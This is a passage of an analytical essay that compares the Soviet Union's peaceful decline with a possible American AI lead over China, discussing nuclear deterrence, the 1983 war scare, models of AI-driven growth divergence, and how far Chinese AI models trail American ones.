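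This fits China and Vietnam well but North Korea badly. By Dimitrov's account, Kim Jong Il's regime adapted only its ideology, yet it survived a famine. There is also a danger of calling a regime adaptable simply because it survived. It is safer to accept Dimitrov's narrower conclusion that falling growth does not by itself bring down a communist regime that can still repress its opponents or point to a believable foreign threat.

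### What a gap can do

A large and growing economic gap is neither sufficient nor necessary to bring a regime down. The regimes in North Korea and Cuba have survived one. South Korea's military-backed government conceded free presidential elections in 1987, when its economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year and outperforming North Korea's.

Falling far behind gives leaders a reason to change something, but the result depends on what they change and whether their soldiers still obey them. Most of the regimes that fell had either opened up their politics or depended on the Soviet Union, which had opened up its own. The survivors kept the party's monopoly on power, and their security forces stayed loyal. A gap may still make collapse more likely, but we can't estimate by how much from these fifteen regimes, because all of them were behind.

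Defenders of the Soviet precedent can reply that North Korea and Cuba are poor comparisons. Neither claimed to be a superpower's equal, so they could fall behind without losing their place in the world, whereas Moscow was unusually sensitive to decline. This is a reasonable explanation for the Soviet retreat abroad, but a less convincing one for the Party's loss of power at home, which came through contested elections and the end of its legal monopoly. North Korea was also competing with South Korea, a richer state that claimed to represent the same nation.

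If only states competing with a superpower count, as the reply implies, the Soviet Union is almost the only case left, and one case is not enough to tell what usually happens.

China today competes with a superpower, so in this respect it resembles the Soviet Union more than North Korea. But a ruling party can give up a contest abroad and stay in power. Vietnam withdrew its army from Cambodia in 1989, and Cuba withdrew its last troops from Angola in 1991. Both ruling parties were still in power twenty years later.

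## Why the Soviet end stayed peaceful, and whether an AI lead would keep it so

Vietnam and Cuba each withdrew from a war in one foreign country, but the Soviet Union withdrew from all the countries between itself and Germany, whose 1941 invasion had led to about 27 million Soviet deaths. Soviet leaders had held on to Eastern Europe partly to stop another army from invading through it. In April 1985 Gorbachev and the other Warsaw Pact leaders renewed their alliance for thirty years, according to *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*. The alliance disbanded six years later without Moscow using force to save it.

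Anyone who hopes to see China retreat in the same way needs to know why Moscow thought it was safe to do so.

### A retreat behind nuclear weapons

The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry think the Soviet nuclear arsenal is a large part of the reason the collapse stayed peaceful. Their article *Pushing and pulling* (2011) argues that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of invasion while making its own expansion too dangerous. A buffer state gives the defender time, because an invader has to cross it first. But if the defender can destroy the invader's cities from its own territory, the invasion is unlikely to start.

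This let Soviet leaders think of Eastern Europe as an expense. Savranskaya's *The Logic of 1989* describes a Politburo meeting on 10 March 1988 at which Gorbachev said that foreign assistance was taking 41 billion roubles a year from the budget. Prime Minister Ryzhkov added that the world price of oil had fallen from 180 to 54 roubles a tonne. Gorbachev concluded that, in dealing with the allies, the Soviet leadership had to take care of its own people first.

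American nuclear weapons also helped keep the peace, because they ruled out preventive war, the most dangerous response to decline. Wohlforth argues that a challenger that knows it is much weaker cannot rationally start such a war, least of all against a nuclear power. So neither side could gain by attacking the other while the Soviet Union declined.

However, the Soviet Union already had hundreds of long-range missiles when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, so a deterrent made retreat safer but was not enough to cause it. Savranskaya gives more weight to Gorbachev's beliefs. According to his aide Chernyaev, Gorbachev told the allied leaders just after Chernenko's funeral in March 1985, "I will not interfere even when you ask me for it." She also finds that Moscow lowered its estimate of Eastern Europe's strategic value after progress in arms control and as trust in the United States grew.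 If the arsenal alone had made the buffer unnecessary, Moscow would not have needed to wait for these changes.

### Soviet doubts about the deterrent

Many scholars assume that by the 1970s both superpowers knew they could always retaliate, and that further nuclear competition was therefore pointless. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* calls this the theory of the nuclear revolution and takes up the political scientist Brendan Green's question of why the two sides kept racing. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Austin Long argued that Soviet leaders did not feel secure. They feared American counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, and doubted that they could keep their own forces safe without a constant effort to match American technology.

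The Soviets had good reason to worry. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) reports American estimates that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and 20 per cent on submarines. The United States had 24 per cent on land and 50 per cent at sea. Most of the Soviet land-based missiles sat in fixed silos, which American satellites could find and increasingly accurate warheads could hit. The United States thought as many as 650 of these missiles might survive a surprise attack. By 1979 the real Soviet figure was about 300, and new American weapons were likely to reduce it.

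In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recall that the Soviet high command believed American missile fields were first-strike weapons. But a Soviet Defence Ministry study concluded in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

This evidence weakens the claim that Moscow felt safe, but does not refute it. If 300 missiles survived and only one in ten reached its target, thirty would still have hit the United States, many of them carrying several warheads. No American president could have invaded Russia at that risk. Soviet leaders seem to have worried less about an invasion in the near future than about the next generation of American weapons and having to back down in a crisis. They also had time to respond, and began to deploy mobile missiles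 that were much harder to find.

Soviet leaders were even willing to give up some of their strength. The START I treaty of July 1991 set the same ceilings for both sides, 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, though its counting rules understated the weapons that bombers could carry. It also required the Soviet Union to halve its force of heavy missiles, which the United States did not have. Deudney and Ikenberry (2009), in *The Unravelling of the Cold War Settlement*, call the arms treaties of the period thoroughly symmetrical and see them as the product of mutual vulnerability. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that Washington used START to tip the balance in its favour, since the treaty cut the Soviet weapons it feared most and left its own advanced weapons relatively free. The second account fits the terms better. But the Soviet government would hardly have signed such a treaty if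 it had expected an attack, so it had probably come to fear the United States less.

### American restraint

Deudney and Ikenberry argue that the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe depended on a judgement that the West would not exploit it. Savranskaya finds that Gorbachev at first hesitated to renounce intervention publicly, partly because he thought the West might use the opportunity to push for rapid change. He later asked West European leaders to use their influence against American interference in the region.

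President George H. W. Bush mostly behaved as Gorbachev hoped. When the Berlin Wall opened, Bush refused to celebrate in public, and he pointed this out to Gorbachev at their summit off Malta that December. In February 1990 his secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Gorbachev that if a united Germany stayed in NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would move "not one inch" to the east. The treaty on German unification that September kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany but did not mention the rest of Eastern Europe.

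Historians still argue about whether Baker's words amounted to a promise. Deudney and Ikenberry accept that there was no explicit agreement against enlarging NATO, but they think this fact is misleading because hardly anyone at the time imagined that NATO would expand so far. Washington was more restrained in its manner than in its aims, since it wanted all of Germany in NATO and got it.

In 1991 Bush was slow to support the breakup of the Soviet Union. His defence secretary, Dick Cheney, wanted to encourage it, but Bush and Baker worried that a nuclear-armed country could fall into a civil war like the one that had begun in Yugoslavia that June. On 1 August Bush warned the Ukrainian parliament against "suicidal nationalism", in a speech critics named "Chicken Kiev". After the August coup, he recognised the Baltic states about a week later than the main West European governments did. In late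 November, just before Ukraine voted for independence, his officials finally let it be known that he would accept the result.

Bush's caution was typical. In *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, a collection introduced by Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), Michael Cox finds that the lessons leaders drew from history made them nervous about revolutionary change, whatever they said about victory in public. American policy therefore deserves no credit for the Soviet Union's dissolution, but it deserves some for how calmly Moscow accepted the loss of Eastern Europe. Wohlforth would reply that a declining Soviet Union had no better option. The best reason to think reassurance mattered is that Moscow had reacted to American strength with alarm only a few years earlier.

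### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. New American Pershing missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes. According to a speech by Andropov published by the National Security Archive (2018), one of the KGB's main objectives since 1981 had been not to miss signs that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack.

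Soviet planners had also built a computer model, VRYAN, to estimate the danger. According to Business Insider, it scored Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. At 60 per cent or above, the Soviet Union was thought strong enough to deter a first strike. Below 40 per cent, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. An American report suggested that the Soviet Union would then attack first within weeks. There is no sign that the Politburo ever intended to follow the model in this way. But VRYAN's designers saw falling far behind as a warning of war, which conflicts with using the Soviet collapse as a precedent for a weaker rival choosing peace.

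How close the two sides came to war in 1983 is disputed. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded that the danger had been serious. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* quotes its finding that the authority to launch Soviet weapons was "held captive" to the succession of dying leaders. Andropov was in hospital during the exercise. But The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) notes that the board had no original Soviet documents and interviewed no Soviet officials. American analysts decided in 1984 that Moscow was only blustering and have reportedly stood by that view.

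The National Security Archive has since found Soviet documents in which members of the Politburo, the military and the intelligence services warn, with varying degrees of alarm, that NATO might use an exercise as cover for an attack. War on the Rocks (2021) cautions that those who call Able Archer a near miss rely heavily on a 1989 memorandum by an American general, Leonard Perroots, whose analysts believed that some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert. An alert is a precaution and does not show that anyone was about to order a strike. The fear was probably real, but a Soviet attack was probably never close.

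In February 1986 Gorbachev said that the world situation in the first half of the 1980s had perhaps been more explosive than at any other time since the Second World War. The Soviet Union was already losing ground to the United States in those years, so decline alone did not produce a peaceful retreat.

### Control of the weapons in 1991

The Soviet president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase that could be used to authorise a nuclear launch. The briefcases sent permission to the General Staff, which would then transmit the codes that unlocked the weapons. When the coup plotters cut Gorbachev's communications on 18 August 1991, his briefcase stopped working, and the officers who looked after it soon returned to Moscow. The other two were with Marshal Yazov, one of the plotters, and his subordinate, General Mikhail Moiseyev.

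So for about three days, no lawful political leader controlled the largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Some specialists consider this one of the most dangerous moments of the period. Others reply that the General Staff kept control of the codes throughout, that nobody had any reason to use them, and that a launch needed the cooperation of many officers. According to later Russian accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If so, the most important safeguard was an informal agreement between three men, which no foreign government could have relied on in advance.

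The breakup of the country created a slower problem by leaving nuclear weapons outside Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles. The Soviet arsenal also included thousands of short-range weapons, which were easier to steal or use without permission. In September 1991 Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev made a similar pledge within days, and by May 1992 all the Soviet short-range weapons were in Russia.

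The long-range weapons took longer. Moscow still held the launch codes, and experts disagree about whether Ukraine could have gained full control of the missiles on its soil. Ukraine had the engineers to try, but would have faced Western sanctions and perhaps a Russian attack. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia would one day threaten it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for money, reactor fuel and assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. The Soviet collapse had given Washington a reason to spend money on making its rival's weapons safer, and it helped pay to dismantle them under a 1991 law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which at first allowed up to $400 million.

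### What the West won

The West gained a great deal in 1989–91. Soviet troops left Eastern Europe, most of its countries became democracies, and the danger of a world war fell sharply. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons. Long (2018), in *Red Glare*, counted more than 1,500 long-range Russian warheads ready for use, while President Vladimir Putin was announcing new kinds of missile and torpedo to carry them.

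Russia's output fell by about two-fifths in the 1990s. After 1998, recovering oil prices helped it rebuild its economy and later its army. It invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, only about thirty years after the Soviet Union ended. Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep NATO's armies out of that war.

In 2009, Deudney and Ikenberry blamed Russia's growing hostility largely on American policy. In their view, the United States had gone back on the Cold War settlement by expanding NATO, leaving the treaty that limited missile defences, and backing oil pipelines designed to avoid Russia. They accepted that the failure of Russian democracy also played a part. Their argument explains Russian resentment better than Russian conquests. Georgia and Ukraine were outside NATO when Russia invaded them, and the countries that had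 joined were safer. Russian leaders could also have resented losing an empire whatever the United States did.

Prevailing over a nuclear power without war does not remove it as a threat. The Soviet Union did not see itself as defeated, and no occupying army remade Russia as the Allies had remade Germany and Japan. A strategist who expects a similar result with China should also expect it to keep its weapons and perhaps recover.

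### Whether China would feel as safe

An American lead in AI could differ from the Soviet Union's decline because it might also seem to threaten China's nuclear deterrent. The precedent is useful only if deterrence holds, but a state that merely feared losing its deterrent might take dangerous steps to keep it. Goldstein and Salib give the example of letting more officers launch nuclear weapons without central approval.

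There are good reasons to think deterrence would hold. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Either would be extremely complex and impossible to test under real conditions, and the other side could keep changing its forces. If a country has 300 separate weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only about 5 per cent. To have even odds, the attacker would need a 99.77 per cent chance against each weapon. This rough calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they would not quite be, but an attacker could not safely count on a better result.

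China's leaders might still not feel safe. Oscar Delaney of IAPS puts the chance at about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He defines such disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. A small lead might grow quickly once AI could improve itself, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice. But Delaney also notes that nuclear weapons would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence, and that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

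The Soviet collapse in 1991 would meet Delaney's definition of disempowerment twice over. The peaceful victory some American strategists hope for is therefore very close to the outcome Beijing would take risks to prevent.

Delaney thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would seriously disrupt the American AI effort, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three figures gives his estimate of about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. They also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China would act and the United States would not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but even a much smaller chance of that outcome would be alarming, because it might start a war between nuclear powers.

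Mistaken fear can still be dangerous. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Suppose a government cares only about staying secure and in power, and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of doing so if it waits. It should act against its rival only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of coming through the conflict. If it thinks waiting gives it only a 30 per cent chance, it might accept much worse odds. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because losing power peacefully is better than dying in a nuclear war. If a peaceful loss is worth half as much as staying secure, and dying in a war is worth nothing, then waiting with a 30 per cent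 chance is worth 0.65, and the government should act only if its chance of coming through is above 65 per cent. Gorbachev could wait because he did not think that American strength put his country's survival in immediate danger.

### Time and trust

Moscow also had time to find out which dangers were real. Soviet experts took about four years to show their leaders that the country could cope with SDI cheaply. If an AI lead appeared within a year or two, China might have to decide how to respond before its experts could tell which dangers were real.

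More time is not always safer, however. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another's abilities. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it encourages governments and companies to neglect safety and security. The Soviet experience supports Brundage more, although Kreps has a point about openness. The years between 1983 and 1987 helped because the two sides used them to talk and could count each other's missiles.

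That kind of reassurance would be harder to provide with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Delaney adds that the United States would struggle to bind itself in advance, since a country with an overwhelming lead could later break its promises with little fear of the consequences. He suggests, among other things, building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. Chinese leaders can also see that Baker's words of February 1990 gave Moscow little protection ten years later.

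Mueller includes technology-sharing among the ways to persuade a rival not to attack. Sharing might be more convincing than a promise because the leading state would give up part of its advantage, but the rival would have to believe the offer. When Reagan offered at Reykjavik to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share their dairy equipment.

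## Whether AI could open a large enough economic gap

Sharing AI with China would also give away the lead that the strategy depends on. If Chinese companies can copy each American advance within a few months, the Chinese economy is unlikely to fall behind. Soviet leaders became alarmed when their economy grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than America's. Some writers on AI expect a growth gap many times larger than that, while many economists doubt that AI will add even one point to growth.

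### How growth could feed on itself

An ordinary economy can use its output to make more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. Easterly and Fischer thought this had happened in the Soviet Union. AGI and robots could remove this limit if they could do all the work that people do. A country could then use part of its output to build more of them, and their labour would produce more output to reinvest.

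In the earlier example of Soviet capital, eight times as much capital raised output by only 54 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.4. If machines could replace workers perfectly, the same increase in capital would raise output to 4.5 times its starting level, and each further doubling of capital would nearly double output.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that this loop would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. With superexponential growth the larger one pulls ahead, even if both have the same technology. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

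Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k measures how strongly output raises the growth rate. The growth rate equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. The table shows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k set at 0.01.

| Year | Output of larger country | Output of smaller country | Ratio | Growth rate of larger country (per cent a year) |
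|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 45 | 20.00 | 1.82 | 11.0 | 20 |
| 49 | 100.00 | 1.96 | 51.0 | 100 |

The ratio takes forty years to rise from 2 to 6, and only nine more to reach 51. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only apply before some physical limit slows growth. Davidson thinks the number of factories and robots might double in about a year soon after AGI arrives, and perhaps in weeks at the limits of technology.

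The equation favours whichever economy starts out larger, which may not be America's. The American economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates but smaller after adjusting for China's lower prices. The case for an American victory therefore depends on the United States getting AGI first and growing past the others while they are still growing at ordinary rates.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

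One of several objections Davidson raises to his own argument is that countries trade, so the loop runs through trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If everyone else had the same technology and traded together, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. The United States would first need more than half of world output to outgrow them.

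Davidson thinks AI could open a large enough gap. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He calculates that a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 70 per cent of world output. However, Britain started from a very small share, and its rise took generations. A bloc of America and its allies would have an easier task, because it already produces more than half of the world's output.

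No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many countries, so a leader that cut off trade would lose a lot of output at first. Davidson supposes that every country would lose two-thirds of its output, and argues that a leader might accept this because very fast growth would soon make up the loss. That is right if growth is already explosive. An economy that doubles every year recovers from such a loss in about nineteen months, but one that doubles every thirty years, as economies roughly have in recent history, needs nearly half a century. No government would accept that loss before growth had sped up, based only on a forecast that it would.

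Davidson worries most about technological diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, imitation or theft. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is why Japan and China could grow much faster than the United States for decades. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single graph of how performance improved with more computing helped others reproduce it. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can also train their own models on its outputs.

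Even the country leading in AI would need other countries' factories. Davidson describes American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Both sides would gain, and American companies would compete for the business, but the robots would be in Germany, where people could take them apart and learn from them.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The US government would have to block sales that would make Americans richer. He thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind.

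Davidson describes outgrowing the world as a route to dominance without aggression, but Beijing might see a blockade meant to keep China behind for good as aggression. Unlike the Western embargo on the Soviet Union, such a blockade would give China's leaders no reason to pull back.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma tries to work out when copying wins and when it loses. He divides the world into a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (Δx), how widely they use it in their economies (Δz), and how much hardware they have to run it on (Δh). Together with ordinary capital, these produce a gap in income (Δy). All the gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality. After the leader's initial head start has faded, they change each year as follows:

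Δx′ = aΔx + βΔz

Δz′ = bΔz + ρΔx − τ(Δz − Δh)

Δh′ = cΔh + μΔy

The τ term acts as a brake only when a country's lead in using AI exceeds its lead in hardware. In that case, the first equation also includes only the use that the hardware allows.

The most important number is a. If it is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At −0.14, for example, half of the technology gap closes in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can catch up, which is a mild form of intelligence explosion.

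In the other feedbacks, companies learn from using AI (β), better AI attracts more use (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ). Where hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ. Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, although the follower copies just as quickly. So a lead can last even if AI does not improve itself. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader uses its higher income to buy most of the chips.

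Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years in each run and drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between three months and two years, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly to new opportunities. The table shows the share of runs that ended in each outcome with the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap closes (per cent) | Gap widens but stays below hundredfold (per cent) | Leader becomes a hundred times richer (per cent) |
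|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24 | 38 | 39 |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20 | 21 | 58 |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In the runs where the gap widened without reaching a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after twenty years. This means the leader grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, close to the difference in the Soviet case.

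### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma warns that the results are not forecasts, so the table's 39 to 62 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of overwhelming dominance. The results depend on the values he chose. He drew the parameter a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the draws were positive. This built into most runs the assumption that AI progress would reinforce itself faster than rivals could copy it. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive a.

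These figures imply that about 78 per cent of runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who thought such progress only 10 per cent likely, but accepted the rest of the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent average across the simulations.

The top of the range is also a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software doubles the effective amount of computing power every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. Multiplying 1.4 by 3 (the increase over the current pace), a half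 and a quarter gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth of the speed-up, the figure would be 0.21.

The other ranges also favour divergence. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for β and ρ, so he draws each from between 0 and 1. Even with the fastest copying and catch-up in his ranges, ab is only 0.108, and about 65 per cent of random pairs of β and ρ have a larger product. He also assumes that a follower does not copy harder as it falls further behind. If it did, he notes, fewer runs would diverge, and the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

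The model is better evidence about what a follower should do. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer before trying to restrict the leader's computing, supply chains and research. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 per cent with it. A Chinese government that believed this would have one more reason to act early.

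### The Soviet gap and the AI gap compared

If two countries start equally rich, one must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become a hundred times richer than the other in twenty years. If the follower grew at 3 per cent, the leader would have to grow at about 30 per cent. The next table compares this with smaller growth leads.

| Growth lead (points a year) | Change in the ratio of outputs after 20 years | Years for the follower's relative size to halve |
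|---|---|---|
| 1 (roughly the Soviet case) | 1.2 times | 70 |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 23 |
| 10 | 6.7 times | 7 |
| 26 (RAND's hundredfold gap) | about 100 times | 3 |

A lead of 26 points would be so much larger than the lead over the Soviet Union that the Soviet case offers little guidance. The Soviet leadership lived with its economic slowdown for more than twenty years before it made large cuts abroad. If the relative size of China's economy halved every three years, its government would have no comparable period to get used to its position.

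Repeating the Soviet gap, however, would not require explosive growth. A lead of one or two percentage points in growth would be enough if it lasted, and AI might provide that even if Davidson is wrong. But a gap of this size pushed Moscow towards retrenchment and did not by itself bring down the Communist Party.

### The case for modest gains

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known low estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving per task. He assumed that about 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, total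 factor productivity would rise by about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 per cent a year.

The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends on its inputs. Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on early experiments with chatbots, before AI systems could work for long stretches on their own. If companies used AI for half of all tasks and saved 40 per cent on each, the same multiplication would give 20 per cent over a decade, or about 1.8 points a year. That would be large by historical standards, and larger than the whole Soviet gap if only one side had it. Acemoglu's approach also leaves out Davidson's loop, because it treats AI as a cheaper way to do existing work rather than as a growing supply of workers.

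In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give a stronger reason to doubt explosive growth: essential tasks that remain hard to improve can hold back the whole economy. Suppose AI did 80 per cent of the work of building a house instantly, while the remaining 20 per cent took as long as before. A builder could then put up at most five times as many houses. A hundredfold increase would require AI to do 99 per cent of the work.

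If this is right, bottlenecks make RAND's most extreme outcomes much harder to reach, but they leave room for a gap larger than the Soviet one. A fivefold rise over twenty years would still add more than 8 percentage points to annual growth. The gap would then depend on whether only America got that extra growth.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies have changed the balance between countries mainly through how widely each country used them, rather than through which country invented the best technology. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain because it had enough ordinary mechanical engineers to spread machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s Japan excelled at making chips and consumer electronics, but the United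 States spread computing more widely through its economy.

Ding and Davidson use "diffusion" to mean different things. Davidson fears that technology will spread from the leading country to its rivals, which would shrink the lead. Ding is concerned with its spread within each country, which could create a lead even if every country had access to the same models. In a 2023 article he described the Soviet Union as much better at inventing than at spreading its inventions, which fits its record with rockets and personal computers. He thinks China has a similar weakness.

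Ding's argument therefore offers some support for an American growth lead, but one that would develop slowly, since these technologies took decades to spread. It also means that rankings of the best AI models are a poor measure of who is winning.

### What AI has added to growth

AI at first raised American growth mainly because companies were investing heavily in the data centres and equipment needed to run it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The net effect was smaller, because much of the equipment was imported. Building a data centre adds to output only until it is finished, so a lasting growth lead requires AI to keep making the rest of the economy more productive.

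Goldman Sachs expected the gains from AI to be modest and fairly similar in America and China. In 2023 it estimated that generative AI would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth by 2034. In 2025 it put the boost to China's growth at 0.2 to 0.3 points by 2030. The dates differ, but the forecasts suggest that AI would raise America's annual growth by only 0.1 or 0.2 points more than China's, a small fraction of the Soviet gap. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these forecasts may well be too low. But better AI would raise growth in both countries, so the difference between them would not necessarily rise in proportion.

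### How far behind China's models are

For most of 2026, the gap between the best American and Chinese models seemed to be shrinking. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in some coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent.

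A small gap in test scores can hide a large difference between models, however. If one model gets 97 questions out of 100 right and another gets 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. Harder tests can show such differences better. At the end of October the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with more difficult software and science tasks. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the new index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth, down from fourth on the old index.

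The lead also changes with each release. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Estimates in months are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind in April 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months in late November. So the gap was probably no smaller at the end of 2026 than its average since 2023.

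A lag of this length would have little effect by itself on the balance of output. Suppose China's output followed the same path as America's, seven months later. If both economies grew by 3 per cent a year, America would be less than 2 per cent ahead. If both doubled every year, it would be 50 per cent ahead. For a seven-month lag to produce a hundredfold gap, output would have to double about every month. As long as both grew at a constant rate, America would grow no faster than China, and the ratio between their outputs would stay the same.

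A real growth lead would open only if the lag lengthened, growth kept accelerating, or China had too few chips to put its AI to work.

### Whether the lag will grow

Qi thinks AI may open a large enough gap, because American companies are closing off distillation, one of the ways China has caught up. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 accounts linked to three Chinese companies. In September it reported the same kind of activity on a larger scale, and it has been adding technical barriers. The Chinese companies have not confirmed the details, so nobody outside them knows how much distillation helped. American controls on chips also limit how much training Chinese companies can do.

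Meanwhile, American companies increasingly use their own AI to develop the next generation. Qi reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mainly because the company uses AI heavily in its research. This is the best evidence so far for the self-reinforcing progress that dominates Sytsma's results. It does not yet show that his *a* is positive, because Chinese companies can use AI for research too. For *a* to be positive, America's lead would have to speed up American progress by more than China gains from copying. Qi accepts that there is not enough evidence to say such a structural gap has formed.

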